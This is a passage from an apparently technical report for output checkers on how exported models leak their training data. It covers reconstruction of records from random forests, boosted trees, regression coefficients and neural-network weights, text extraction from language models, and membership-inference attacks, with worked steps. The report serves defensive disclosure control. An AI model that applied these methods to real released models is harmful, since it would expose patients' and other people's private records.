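3. In tree 1, one record with outcome 1 has f3 = 1 and the other has f3 = 0 and f2 = 1. Tree 2 has only one record with f2 = 1, so the record with f3 = 1 must have f2 = 0.
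4. The only leaf of tree 2 that fits this record also requires f1 = 1 and f4 = 1, so its full record is 1, 0, 1, 1.

Neither tree uses all four attributes, yet together they reveal two complete records and 13 of the 16 attribute values. Steps 3 and 4 depend on matching a record in one tree with the same record in the other. Matching is easy with four records but very hard with hundreds, because a leaf shows how many records meet its conditions but not which ones.

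Ferry and colleagues therefore give the matching to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints. The unknowns are every attribute of every record and the leaf where each record falls in each tree. The records in each leaf must add up to the stored counts, and each record must meet the conditions on its path. The solver fills in the values that the constraints force, tries a value where they leave a choice, and goes back to try another when it reaches a contradiction.

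With bagging, the solver also has to work out how many times each record appears in each tree. Ferry and colleagues allow zero to seven appearances, since the chance of more is about one in 100,000. For a sample drawn from 100 records, a given record has a 37% chance of appearing zero times, 37% once, 18% twice and 6% three times. Many datasets may fit the counts, so the solver looks for the one whose implied numbers of draws are most likely.

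### What the experiments found

Ferry and colleagues tested the attack on criminal records from Florida (the COMPAS data), US census records and credit-card customers in Taiwan. They converted every attribute to yes-or-no form and drew five random samples of 100 records. On each sample, they trained forests of 1 to 100 trees with a maximum depth of 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 or unlimited. They then paired each reconstructed record with a real one so that the pairs matched as closely as possible overall, and measured the share of attributes that differed.

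Without bagging, the error reached zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests. The solver needed two to three minutes on average for forests of 100 trees with no depth limit. Ferry and colleagues also tried these settings on larger samples, and the error stayed at or close to zero.

| Dataset | Yes-or-no attributes | Average time for 100 records | Largest sample | Average time for that sample |
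|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 15 | 1.7 minutes | 1,500 | 2.0 hours |
| Census | 20 | 3.3 minutes | 750 | 3.9 hours |
| Credit | 22 | 2.8 minutes | 500 | 1.7 hours |

With bagging, the attack recovered about 90–95% of the data, and more trees did not improve this. To find out why, Ferry and colleagues used the true records to work out the most plausible number of times each tree drew each record, then reconstructed the data from those numbers. The error fell close to zero, even when they counted every attribute the trees left undetermined as wrong. So bagging protects people mainly because the attacker does not know which records each tree used.

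The protection from bagging may be weaker than it looks. A forest saved by scikit-learn contains each tree's random seed, and the seed and the number of records are enough to regenerate the row numbers drawn for that tree. Those row numbers show how often each row appears in each tree, which the solver in these experiments had to guess. An attacker would not need to know whose row is whose to use them. An environment that relies on bagging should have the researcher delete the seeds before export.

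Bagging does help against other attacks, such as membership inference. Preen and Smith found that turning off bagging, growing deep trees and using many trees were among the settings that made forests most vulnerable to that attack. On one medical dataset, avoiding the risky settings lowered the forest's best AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13.

### How far the result extends

These experiments show that a forest file can amount to a copy of its training data, but not that every one does. A hundred records with 20 attributes each make 2,000 unknown values, and a forest of 100 fully grown trees can have thousands of leaves. If each patient has 20 yes-or-no attributes, the forest trained on 10,000 patients, with 20 leaves per tree and two outcomes, has 4,000 counts for 200,000 unknown values. Those counts are generally too few to determine every value, but they may determine some.

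The attack also needs the model file and the counts stored in it. Ferry and colleagues leave the case without counts for future work. The forest could still make predictions without the counts, because it needs only the shares. But by default scikit-learn stores enough to recover the counts, since a share of 0.25 in a leaf of 12 gives a count of 3. The attacker in the experiments also knew the number of records, though Gorgé and colleagues later showed that a similar attack can work without it.

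For forests with bagging, the reported accuracy was compared with random guessing among the allowed values, which is a weaker baseline than guessing the most common value of each attribute. On the credit data with the default settings (bagging, 100 trees and unlimited depth), the solver found no solution in four out of five runs. The averages leave these runs out, so the result there depends on one sample.

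Zero error is more convincing, but it does not mean every recovered person was unique. On the 1,500 COMPAS records, fully grown forests without bagging predicted only 70.4% of their own training outcomes correctly. Since such trees stop only at pure leaves or identical inputs, the mistakes must come from people with identical attributes and different outcomes. For these people, the attack recovers something like a detailed frequency table. The forests' accuracy on new people was 65.0%, only slightly below their training accuracy, so a forest can reveal its data without being badly overfitted.

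For a secure research environment, the most important gap in the evidence is that Ferry and colleagues varied the depth of the trees but not the size of the leaves. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, which for 100 records is about three per leaf on average, and some leaves may hold only one. Forests of depth 2, with at most four leaves per tree, revealed some information, but without bagging the reconstruction error stopped falling before it reached zero. No forest in the main experiments had to keep at least ten people in each leaf. The argument that large leaves can combine to expose someone therefore rests on the arithmetic of overlapping counts, with only indirect support from the experiments.

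The difficulty of the computation is not a dependable safeguard either. Ferry and colleagues prove that the reconstruction problem is NP-hard by showing how to turn any problem from a standard family of hard logic problems into a forest. Reconstruction is therefore hard for some forests, but not necessarily for real ones. On the COMPAS data, the time grew roughly with the number of records to the power of 1.7. If that trend continued, 10,000 records would take about two days. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that leading optimisation programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better methods and hardware. If such gains continue, a forest that is too slow to attack when it is published may become practical to attack later.

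### Boosted trees

In a boosted model, such as one made with the widely used XGBoost library, the leaves hold corrections to the earlier trees' predictions instead of outcome shares. The model file does not list how many people in each leaf had each outcome, but an outsider can work out these counts for the first tree.

Suppose an XGBoost model predicts strokes and starts by giving everyone a probability of 0.5. For each person, XGBoost calculates a gradient, which is the predicted probability p minus the true outcome, and a Hessian, which is p(1 − p). At this stage the gradient is 0.5 for someone who had no stroke and −0.5 for someone who did, and the Hessian is 0.25 for everyone. XGBoost saves the total Hessian, H, for each node. The correction in a leaf is −G/(H + λ) times a learning rate, where G is the total gradient and λ is a setting that keeps corrections small. Take a leaf with H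 = 3.0 and a correction of −0.375, in a model with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.3. Since 3.0/0.25 = 12, the leaf holds 12 people. Solving the formula for G gives 5.0, so people without a stroke outnumber people with one by ten. Therefore 11 had no stroke and one did.

XGBoost's nearest equivalent to a minimum leaf size, min_child_weight, sets a minimum for H, not for the number of people. Each person adds at most 0.25 to H in a model like this one, so the default of 1 guarantees only that each leaf holds at least four people. A checker who wants to guarantee at least ten needs a value of 2.5 or more. Preen and Smith found that low values of this setting were a main sign of vulnerability to membership inference.

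*TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) uses the first tree in this way to attack federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their records. The attacker is a participant, such as a hospital, that follows the rules but studies the trees it receives. It uses another participant's first tree to estimate the number of people and their outcomes, and writes a rough record for each person from the conditions on the paths. It then uses the later trees to narrow the ranges of the attributes. On a public dataset about strokes, the attack recovered at least 73.05% of the data in every system tested, and up to 95.63% when only the most important attributes counted. Adding noise for differential privacy only partly reduced the attack's success and made the models much less accurate.

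Part of any such score comes from easy guesses, because most people in a medical dataset do not have most conditions. The attack also benefited from access to trees during training, and in some of the systems those trees came from one participant's records alone. But a boosted model that a researcher trains and exports from a single environment also consists of trees built from one organisation's records, so the exported file probably gives an outsider similar material.

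### Several good models from the same data

Research projects often export more than one model. A team may publish its main model, a version that leaves out a test small clinics do not offer, and another that a journal reviewer asked for. Checkers usually review each one separately.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an organisation releases many models from the Rashomon set, which contains all the models within a small margin of the best one's accuracy, typically 1–3%. The study used small decision trees, each trained on every record. To an attacker, a batch of such trees is the same as a random forest without bagging, and Ferry and colleagues reconstructed the training data from forests of that kind without error.

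Hsu and colleagues ran the same attack on increasingly large sets of the trees, from 1 to 200, with 100 training records. The reconstruction became more accurate as they added trees. It was also more accurate when they chose trees whose predictions differed as much as possible than when they chose trees similar to the best one, because different trees add new constraints instead of repeating the same grouping. One small tree leaks little, and Hsu and colleagues prove that the information a tree can carry about its training data grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves multiplied by the logarithm of the number of attributes. But a collection of trees can be dangerous even if a checker could safely approve each one.

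Hsu and colleagues distinguish this leakage from membership inference. They prove that when K of n records are replaced, every tree in the old Rashomon set is still in the new one if the margin grows by 2K/n. Knowing which trees are in the set therefore reveals little about whether a particular person was in a large dataset. For one changed person, the increase is 0.02 percentage points with 10,000 records, but two points with the 100 records in their own experiment. Two points is as large as a typical margin, so the result is little reassurance for small studies. The result also covers only which trees belong to the set, not the counts in their leaves, and adding one person changes a count in every tree.

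### Where to apply the minimum count

An environment that keeps the minimum-count rule for forests has to decide which groups the rule covers. Checking each leaf is simple and limits each person's influence on a prediction. But it ignores how leaves from different trees overlap, so it would pass the two trees that isolate all 100 patients in the age and blood-pressure example. It would also pass any number of trees trained on the same data, as long as each tree passed on its own.

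If the rule covers leaf intersections, very few forests can pass it. With 10,000 records and a minimum of ten people per intersection, there can be at most 1,000 intersections. Two independent trees with 20 leaves each make 400 intersections of about 25 people, which would probably pass, but a third tree would reduce the average to 1.25. If each tree has a single split and two equal leaves, about eight independent trees reach the limit. Gorgé and colleagues cite evidence that forests typically need 10 to 30 trees before their accuracy levels off. A forest could have somewhat more trees if they were correlated, and any number if it used only a few coarse inputs, because many people would have identical rows. But the rule would block nearly every useful forest trained on the detailed medical and administrative records that researchers use in secure environments.

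It would also block many forests that reveal almost nothing about anyone, since an isolated person may have very little effect on the predictions. Adding noise to the counts is an alternative, but Gorgé and colleagues found that the only noisy forests that fully resisted reconstruction predicted no better than a constant guess.

Table publishers have faced a version of this problem for decades, and Vidal and Ferry describe the optimisation programs that choose which extra cells to withhold along with a small one. In a simple two-way table, a program can efficiently calculate what a reader could deduce about the withheld cells. This is much harder for tables that share cells with one another, and a forest of 100 trees is like 100 such tables. Vidal and Ferry argue that privacy depends on whether many different datasets still fit everything published. This is a better test than the number of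 people in a leaf or an intersection, but a checker cannot apply it by counting.

Leaf intersections can still serve as a warning sign. Preen and Smith combined small groups with two other signs, too few records for the number of parameters and predictions made with complete certainty, and tested about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. Nearly all the models with the combined sign showed some vulnerability to membership inference. Under a stricter test, which required the attack to beat chance while wrongly identifying only 1% of non-members as members, 451 combinations were vulnerable, and the signs no longer separated them from the rest. A checker who finds that a forest isolates most patients has reason to investigate further, particularly whether the leaves are small and whether the file still contains the counts and seeds.

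## Regression coefficients and neural-network weights: when parameters hold records

A tree or forest file contains groups of people that a checker can count. A regression or neural-network file contains only parameters, each of which generally depends on every training record, so there are no groups to which a checker can apply the minimum-count rule. Checkers usually release regression coefficients after a brief look. Neural-network weights are fitted in a similar way, but attackers have recovered recognisable training images from them.

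### Why regression coefficients are usually safe

A hospital might use a regression to predict how many days patients will stay from the number of medicines they take. The program chooses the constant a and the slope b that minimise the sum of squared differences between each patient's actual stay, y, and the predicted stay, a + bx. These two coefficients depend only on five totals: the number of patients and the sums of x, y, x² and xy. Nobody can recover the stays of 5,000 patients from the two coefficients, because many different sets of patients would give the same values. A regression with 12 coefficients needs 90 totals, still far fewer than the values in most datasets. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* therefore classes the weights of a linear regression as aggregate statistics.

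Regression coefficients count as safe, unlike table totals, because no coefficient belongs to one person and adding a person changes them all. In *Operationalising 'safe statistics'*, Ritchie acknowledges that "safe" is relative and that the usual rule requiring ten more records than coefficients has no strict statistical basis. The rule is mainly a reminder to researchers that they should be estimating a genuine regression.

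### Regressions that reproduce a table

A regression is called saturated if all its inputs are yes-or-no indicators and it includes every combination of them. Its coefficients contain the same information as a table of group averages. For example, a clinic with 40 staff might publish a salary regression with a constant of £31,000 and coefficients of £42,000 for doctors, −£9,000 for part-time staff, and a further −£6,000 for people who are both. Adding these four numbers gives the average salary of the part-time doctors, £58,000.

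| Group | People | Coefficients to add | Average salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time nurses | 20 | constant | £31,000 |
| Full-time doctors | 9 | constant, doctor | £73,000 |
| Part-time nurses | 10 | constant, part-time | £22,000 |
| Part-time doctors | 1 | all four | £58,000 |

The clinic has one part-time doctor, so the last row is her salary. The regression has 36 residual degrees of freedom and would pass the usual check.

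Output checkers may miss such regressions, although Ritchie and colleagues expect them to be easy to spot because they are likely only with one or two yes-or-no inputs. One exam for output checkers included a wage regression with indicators for being male, being white and being both. Ritchie shows that the coefficients give the average wage of each of the four groups, and reports that the vast majority of candidates did not notice.

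A regression that is not saturated can still expose a person who is alone in a category. Suppose the salary regression also includes age and an indicator for each job title, and the hospital employs one perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine. The perfusionist coefficient affects only her predicted salary, so the program can set it to make her prediction exactly right without making anyone else's worse. Anyone who knows her age and the other inputs can calculate her salary from the coefficients.

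Ritchie considers this too unlikely to worry about, because the reader would have to know all her other inputs and that she was the only one in her category, and a competent researcher would have no reason to keep a category with one person in it. This reasoning is weaker for machine learning, because software commonly creates an indicator for every category automatically, and a model may have thousands of them. Many programs penalise large coefficients, which makes the prediction approximate, but in a logistic regression the sign of a lone patient's coefficient may still suggest whether they had the outcome. A checker can catch these cases by applying an ordinary minimum count to the number of people with each indicator.

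### Solving for the one missing record

Someone who knows every record but one can often work out the missing one from a model's parameters, however large the dataset. For example, a regression fitted to five invented patients gives −0.7 + 1.9x, and the attacker knows everything except how long the fifth patient stayed.

| Patient | Medicines | Actual days | Predicted days | Actual minus predicted |
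|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.9 | −2.9 |
| 5 | 5 | ? | 8.8 | ? |

In a least-squares regression with a constant, the differences in the last column always add up to zero, because otherwise the program could improve the fit by changing the constant. The four known differences add up to −2.2, so the fifth is 2.2 and the patient stayed 8.8 + 2.2 = 11 days.

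The attacker does not need to know how many medicines the fifth patient takes. Because the fitted slope is the best possible, the differences multiplied by the number of medicines also add up to zero. For the four known patients this sum is −11.0, so the fifth patient's difference times the number of medicines is 11.0. Dividing by that patient's difference, 2.2, gives five medicines. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, prove that the same approach recovers the whole missing record from linear, logistic and similar regressions with a constant and any number of inputs. The attack does not depend on overfitting. It would still work with 5,000 patients, when the regression would have 4,998 residual degrees of freedom.

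*Disclosure control for regression outputs* (Ritchie, 2011) shows that an attacker with two regressions needs to know much less. Suppose the hospital published a regression on the first four patients, 1.5 + 0.8x, before the fifth arrived. Predictions from a regression with a constant have the same average as the actual outcomes. The first four patients take 2.5 medicines on average, so their average stay was 1.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.5 days, or 14 days in total. If the fifth patient takes five medicines, the new average is 3, and the five-patient regression gives an average stay of 5.0 days, or 25 in total. The fifth patient stayed 25 − 14 = 11 days. The attacker needed both regressions, the number of patients, the average number of medicines, which researchers routinely publish, and the new patient's number of medicines, but no other patient's record. If several patients join between the two regressions,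 the attacker learns only their combined stay.

Rounding offers some protection in print. A constant printed to two decimal places may be off by as much as 0.005 days per patient, which is 25 days over 5,000 patients and enough to hide anyone's stay. A saved model normally stores about 16 digits, so rounding offers no such protection there. Attackers who know everyone else's record are rare. Balle and colleagues call such an attacker unrealistic, but assume one because a model that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones. In a study of 15 patients on one ward, a nurse might know nearly all the other patients' records.

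### More weights than records

Neural networks usually fail the degrees-of-freedom rule by a wide margin. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a network with about 4.1 million parameters and 500 training images. Like a regression with as many coefficients as records, a large network can reproduce every outcome in its training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) notes that standard training methods reach over 90% accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection even when the labels are random, which leaves no pattern to learn.

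But the rule covers only whether someone who already knows people's inputs can use the model to reproduce their outcomes. It does not cover whether anyone could recover the inputs, such as a patient's scan or medical history. A small network can pass the rule and still reveal a training record. Balle and colleagues recovered images from a network with about 8,000 weights and 10,000 training records, which leaves about 2,000 residual degrees of freedom. To judge a network, a checker needs to know how much its weights depend on particular people.

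### What memorisation means

Feldman defines memorisation by comparing models trained with and without a record. Suppose 95 of 100 networks trained with a certain patient's record predict that patient's outcome correctly, but only 20 of 100 trained without it do. The record's memorisation score is then 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A typical patient's record scores close to zero, because networks trained on the other records predict the outcome about as well.

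The average of these scores over all training records equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data, the usual measure of overfitting. A model with a small gap can therefore still have completely memorised a few people's records. If a model memorises the outcomes of 100 patients out of 10,000 and none of the others, the gap is only one percentage point. Balle and colleagues' digit networks had a gap of less than one point.

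Feldman's definition covers only the label, or outcome. A network can memorise that an unusual patient died without storing enough to rebuild the patient's record. But in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) describe prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate model must encode essentially all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the prediction.

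### Why accurate models may need to remember rare cases

Feldman's explanation starts from the fact that many datasets have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of case together make up a large share of the data. Suppose one patient in the training data has a rare metabolic disorder and was readmitted. If one in 10,000 patients has the disorder, a model trained on 10,000 records will probably be used on others with it, and memorising this patient's outcome will help predict theirs. If the disorder affects one person in ten million, memorising the outcome is almost useless. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two situations. Fitting both kinds of case gives the best predictions overall, so the model also memorises people whose records will never improve predictions for anyone else.

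The argument assumes that rare groups make up a substantial share of the data and that the other records do not already predict their outcomes. It also assumes that what the model learns from one member of a group carries over to the rest, and that the recorded outcome is more likely right than wrong. In a numerical example, Feldman takes 50,000 records from 50,000 possible groups whose frequencies follow a standard long-tailed pattern. About 17% of the records are the only ones from their group. A model that did not fit them would have an error rate about seven percentage points higher than the best possible rate of about 15%.

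Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea by training thousands of image classifiers on random 70% samples of the data and comparing, for each image, the classifiers trained with it and those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by about 2.6. This modest difference is in the direction the theory predicts. They also found 1,298 test images for which a single memorised training image made a substantial difference. Memorisation played a much smaller role on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, where examples of the same digit look alike.

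In an experiment reported in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an image model trained with memorisation suppressed failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training examples. For larger classes, accuracy sometimes improved and sometimes did not. If medical data behave similarly, suppressing memorisation in a hospital's model would reduce accuracy mainly for patients with rare conditions.

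A model needs to memorise less when it has more data from the same group. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) studies how to recognise members of a group from n examples with d measurements each. With one or a few examples, any accurate model must hold information about the training records beyond what it needs to know about the group, and the amount of this extra information grows in proportion to d. In one of the paper's settings, the minimum amount is roughly proportional to d/n, so a model trained on ten examples must hold about a tenth as much in total as a model trained on one.

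These results do not show that every accurate model leaks. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* considers it unclear whether the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) concludes from recent work that whether an accurate model memorises training data depends on how one defines memorisation and represents the model. In some cases, a suitable random compression of the trained model can avoid memorisation.

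### Recovering images from the weights alone

Haim and colleagues gave the first demonstration that an attacker can recover many actual training records from a classifier's weights. Their method relies on a theorem about networks with two outcome classes that have trained for a very long time. Under certain conditions, the direction of the final weights satisfies

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ is the full list of weights, xᵢ is a training record and yᵢ is its class, +1 or −1. The gradient ∇Φ lists how much a slight change in each weight would change the network's output for that record. The number λᵢ is zero unless the record lies on the margin, where the network classifies records correctly but with the least confidence. The formula closely resembles the one for a support-vector machine, but the network's file contains only the sum, so an attacker has to work out which records produced it.

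The attacker starts with random images and random values of λ and adjusts them until the sum matches the weights in the file. For the network with 4.1 million parameters, this gives about 4.1 million equations for the 1.5 million pixel values in its 500 training images.

Haim and colleagues trained this network to separate photographs of animals from photographs of vehicles, and another to separate odd from even handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 500 images for a million passes. The networks classified 77.6% and 88.0% of new images correctly, respectively. The attack recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable, though only images on the margin came out well.

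The attack also produced many images that matched no training image. Haim and colleagues ran it 100 times on each network and chose the best results by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker would not have. An attacker could see that a picture showed a horse but could not tell whether that horse was in the training data. In 2023, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* extended the work to more than two classes, a more common way of training, and networks trained on 5,000 images.

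### Recovering one image with knowledge of the others

Balle and colleagues described a three-step attack, assuming that the attacker knows the network's starting weights, how it was trained, and every training record except one.

1. The attacker collects thousands of other images of a similar kind. For each, the attacker trains a copy of the network on the known records plus that image.
2. The attacker trains a second network to take the weights of any of these copies as input and return the image that went into it.
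3. The attacker gives the second network the weights of the real model, and it returns an estimate of the missing image.

Balle and colleagues repeated the last step for 1,000 target images in each collection and measured the average squared difference between the pixels of the recovered and the real image. Their benchmark was the closest image the attacker already had, which gave an error of 0.0232 for handwritten digits and 0.0291 for colour photographs.

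| Images | Weights | Known training records | Records minus weights | Error of recovered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.0089 |
| Digits | 8,000 | 1,000 | −7,000 | 0.0094 |
| Photographs | 55,000 | 5,000 | −50,000 | 0.0049 |
| Photographs | 55,000 | 50,000 | −5,000 | 0.0039 |

All four errors are well below the benchmark. The degrees-of-freedom rule would approve the network in the first row and reject the others, but the attack worked about equally well on digit networks that passed the rule and those that failed it. Increasing the digit network's size tenfold also made almost no difference. Deleting part of the file would not reliably stop the attack, which still beat the benchmark using only 2% of the digit network's weights.

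The attack failed when the attacker did not know the starting weights. The error rose to 0.0695 for digits and 0.0931 for photographs, far worse than the benchmark, and training five million copies of the digit network did not help. A network is therefore protected against this attack if a researcher trains it from random starting weights and exports it without them. A network adapted from a publicly available model does not have this protection, because anyone can download the starting weights.

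### Where the research stands

Both 2022 studies were early demonstrations on small networks, and later work has improved the methods without removing most of their limits. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025), researchers recovered images that looked identical to the originals from a network trained on 100 photographs. The network's last layer had four times as many weights as the training data had values, and the attacker needed to know that layer's starting weights. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) uses the change in all the weights during training, so the attacker must know all the starting weights. It also assumes that every record has the same overall size after scaling.

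Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (*No Prior, No Leakage*, 2025) found a basic weakness in the attack by Haim and colleagues. Replacing one training record in the sum with two others, shifted in opposite directions, can give exactly the same weights. For example, a 60-year-old patient could become a 50-year-old and a 70-year-old who each count half as much, if the same units of the network respond to all three. Refael and colleagues prove that infinitely many training sets can therefore fit the weights equally well, some arbitrarily far from the real one. In their experiments, recovery worsened as the attacker's starting guess about the range of the data became less accurate.

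An attacker targeting hospital data would know a good deal about that range, since ages are between 0 and about 110 and a yes-or-no variable can't be 0.5. This would rule out many false solutions but not the 50-year-old and the 70-year-old. Haim and colleagues left tabular data for future work, as did the 2023 extension, so their results give little direct evidence about the tables in most secure research environments.

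Researchers also disagree about what counts as reconstruction. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed ten attacks on image models and found no agreed definition of reconstruction or measure of its success. Several of the attacks search for an input that the model assigns to a class with high confidence, which tends to produce a typical member of the class, not a training record. A typical image of a horse is harmless, but in a face-recognition model each class is a person, so a typical image may be enough to identify someone.

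### Text extraction from language models

Language models can reveal training data more directly because they generate text, the same kind of data they were trained on. Balle and colleagues describe two earlier attacks. In one, the attacker gives the model the beginning of a training text and has the model continue it, which can reveal details such as a credit card number. In the other, researchers generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and searched it for passages from the training data.

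Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu cite an estimate that attackers could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, including personal addresses. They argue that the long-tail explanation applies here too, because a language model predicts each word from the preceding ones and many sequences of words are rare. A hospital that trains a language model on clinical letters therefore can't assume that the model will produce only general medical language. The ChatGPT estimate can't be applied to the letters, because the amount an attacker could extract depends on the model, the data and the training.

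### When recovery is more likely

Small training sets are more exposed to an attacker who has only the model file. Haim and colleagues found that images became harder to recover as they trained the same network on more of them. But a larger training set does not protect against an attacker who knows the other records, since Balle and colleagues recovered photographs about as well with 50,000 known images as with 5,000.

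Unusual people are at greater risk in all these models. An outlier in a small regression category gets their own coefficient, and a network is more likely to memorise a rare case than a common one. Haim and colleagues' attack exposes the records on the margin, so a data holder cannot assume that the risk is spread evenly.

Repeated records increase the risk, because each copy affects the weights again. Hospital data often contain several rows for the same patient. Ten visits by one patient with a rare disease do not reduce the need for memorisation the way ten different patients would, even though they may look like ten examples of the disease. Similarly, a language model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data.

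Studies disagree on whether longer training makes records easier to recover. Longer training lets a network fit every record, including the unusual ones, and Haim and colleagues recovered better images from networks that had trained for longer. Balle and colleagues found slightly worse recovery after more than doubling the training time. Refael and colleagues conclude that more extensive training makes the attack by Haim and colleagues less reliable when the attacker knows nothing about the data. A checker should not treat either short or long training as a safeguard. It is more useful to ask whether the starting weights are public, or whether the exported file includes them or the random seed that generated them, because several of the most accurate attacks depend on the starting weights.

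## What a model's predictions reveal about a training record

The most accurate attacks on neural networks need the model's weights, so a hospital can block them by keeping the model on its own server and accepting only queries. The predictions still depend on the training records. An outsider who already has a person's details can enter them and use the prediction to judge whether that person was in the training data, or to guess a missing detail.

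### Why training records get better predictions

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a penalty for poor predictions. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the outcome that occurred. Training directly lowers the loss on the training records, but it lowers the loss on other people's records only as far as they follow the same patterns. The model therefore tends to give higher probabilities to the true outcomes of people in its training data than to those of other people.

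The size of this effect varies from person to person. Ana and Ben are invented patients who both returned to hospital within thirty days. Ana is 78, with heart failure and four earlier stays. Ben is 24 and had a routine operation. The table shows the probability of readmission a model might give each of them.

| Patient | Trained without the patient | Trained with the patient | Loss without | Loss with |
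|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 0.08 | 0.62 | 2.53 | 0.48 |

Ana's record hardly changes the model because hundreds of other patients resemble her, but nobody resembles Ben, so the model can fit his outcome only by memorising it.

The simplest membership attack labels everyone with a low loss as a member of the training data. It would label Ana a member in both cases and would probably miss Ben, whose loss is higher than Ana's even after the model has trained on his record. Preen and Smith explain that a good model is confident wherever similar people had the same outcome, whether or not they were in the training data.

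Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this simple attack on an image classifier, using 25,000 training photographs and 25,000 others. Of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, 48% were in the training data, which is no better than guessing. Of the 1% with the highest loss, none were. The attack could therefore show that a photograph was absent from the training data but not that it was present.

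### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' method can be used to test whether Ben was in the hospital's data. An attacker would compare the model's answer about Ben with the answers of similar models, some trained on his record and some not.

1. The attacker collects records from a similar population and trains many comparison models of the same type on random samples, half of them with Ben's record and half without. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models for most of their datasets.
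2. The attacker enters Ben's details into every comparison model, notes the probability p that it gives to his true outcome, and converts it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds depend only on p, as the loss does, but they roughly follow a bell curve, while the probabilities crowd together near 0 and 1.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from the models that trained on Ben's record and another to the values from the models that did not.
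4. The attacker sends Ben's details to the hospital's model and converts its answer in the same way.
5. The attacker divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker labels Ben a member.

Suppose the curve for models trained with Ben's record has an average of 0.5, the curve for models trained without it has an average of −2.4, and both have a standard deviation of 0.6. The hospital's model returns 0.55, which is 0.2 in log-odds, so the likelihood ratio is about 10,500. For Ana, the averages might be 2.3 and 2.2 with standard deviations of 0.5, and an answer of 0.91 gives a ratio of 1.03. The attacker can confidently claim that Ben's record was in the training data, but can't make a confident claim about Ana's.

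The figure of 10,500 is a rough estimate, because the hospital's answer lies more than four standard deviations from the average of the second curve, and 128 models are too few to show whether the bell curve is accurate that far out.

The attacker also needs to know Ben's full record, including the outcome, and to have similar data to train on. Carlini and colleagues describe a version that needs less computation. It uses only models trained without the target's record and checks whether the real model's confidence on that record is unusually high. The attacker can train these models before choosing any targets. When each attack wrongly labelled 0.1% of non-members as members, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

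### How an average hides the people at risk

An attack's true positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom it labels as members. Its false positive rate is the share of people outside the training data whom it labels as members. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Suppose that 10,000 people are in the training data and 10,000 others are not, and an attack guesses which group each person belongs to. One attack is always right about 20 particular people and guesses at random for the rest, so on average it is right about 20 + 9,990 = 10,010 people, an accuracy of 50.05%. Another attack has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person, so its overall accuracy is the same. A checker who saw only that number would dismiss both attacks. The second is useless, but the first reliably reveals whether each of those 20 people was in the training data.

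Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The table shows their results for two attacks on the photograph classifier.

| Attack | Accuracy over all photographs | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss means member | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

With 25,000 photographs in each group, the likelihood-ratio attack correctly identifies about 2,100 training photographs and wrongly labels 25 others as training photographs. The simple attack identifies essentially none, although the two attacks differ in accuracy by only four points.

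Low overfitting did not guarantee privacy either. At very low false positive rates, the photograph classifier was easier to attack than a classifier for the larger ImageNet collection, even though it was 90% accurate on new images and the ImageNet classifier was 65% accurate.

Low false positive rates are hard to measure on small datasets. If a hospital has 1,000 patients outside the training data, a false positive rate of 0.1% means wrongly labeling one of them as a member. An attack that labels four patients as members could be right about three by chance. Four random picks from equal numbers of members and non-members would include at least three members 31% of the time. Preen and Smith therefore calculate how likely random guessing is to do as well as the attack.

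### When membership is itself sensitive

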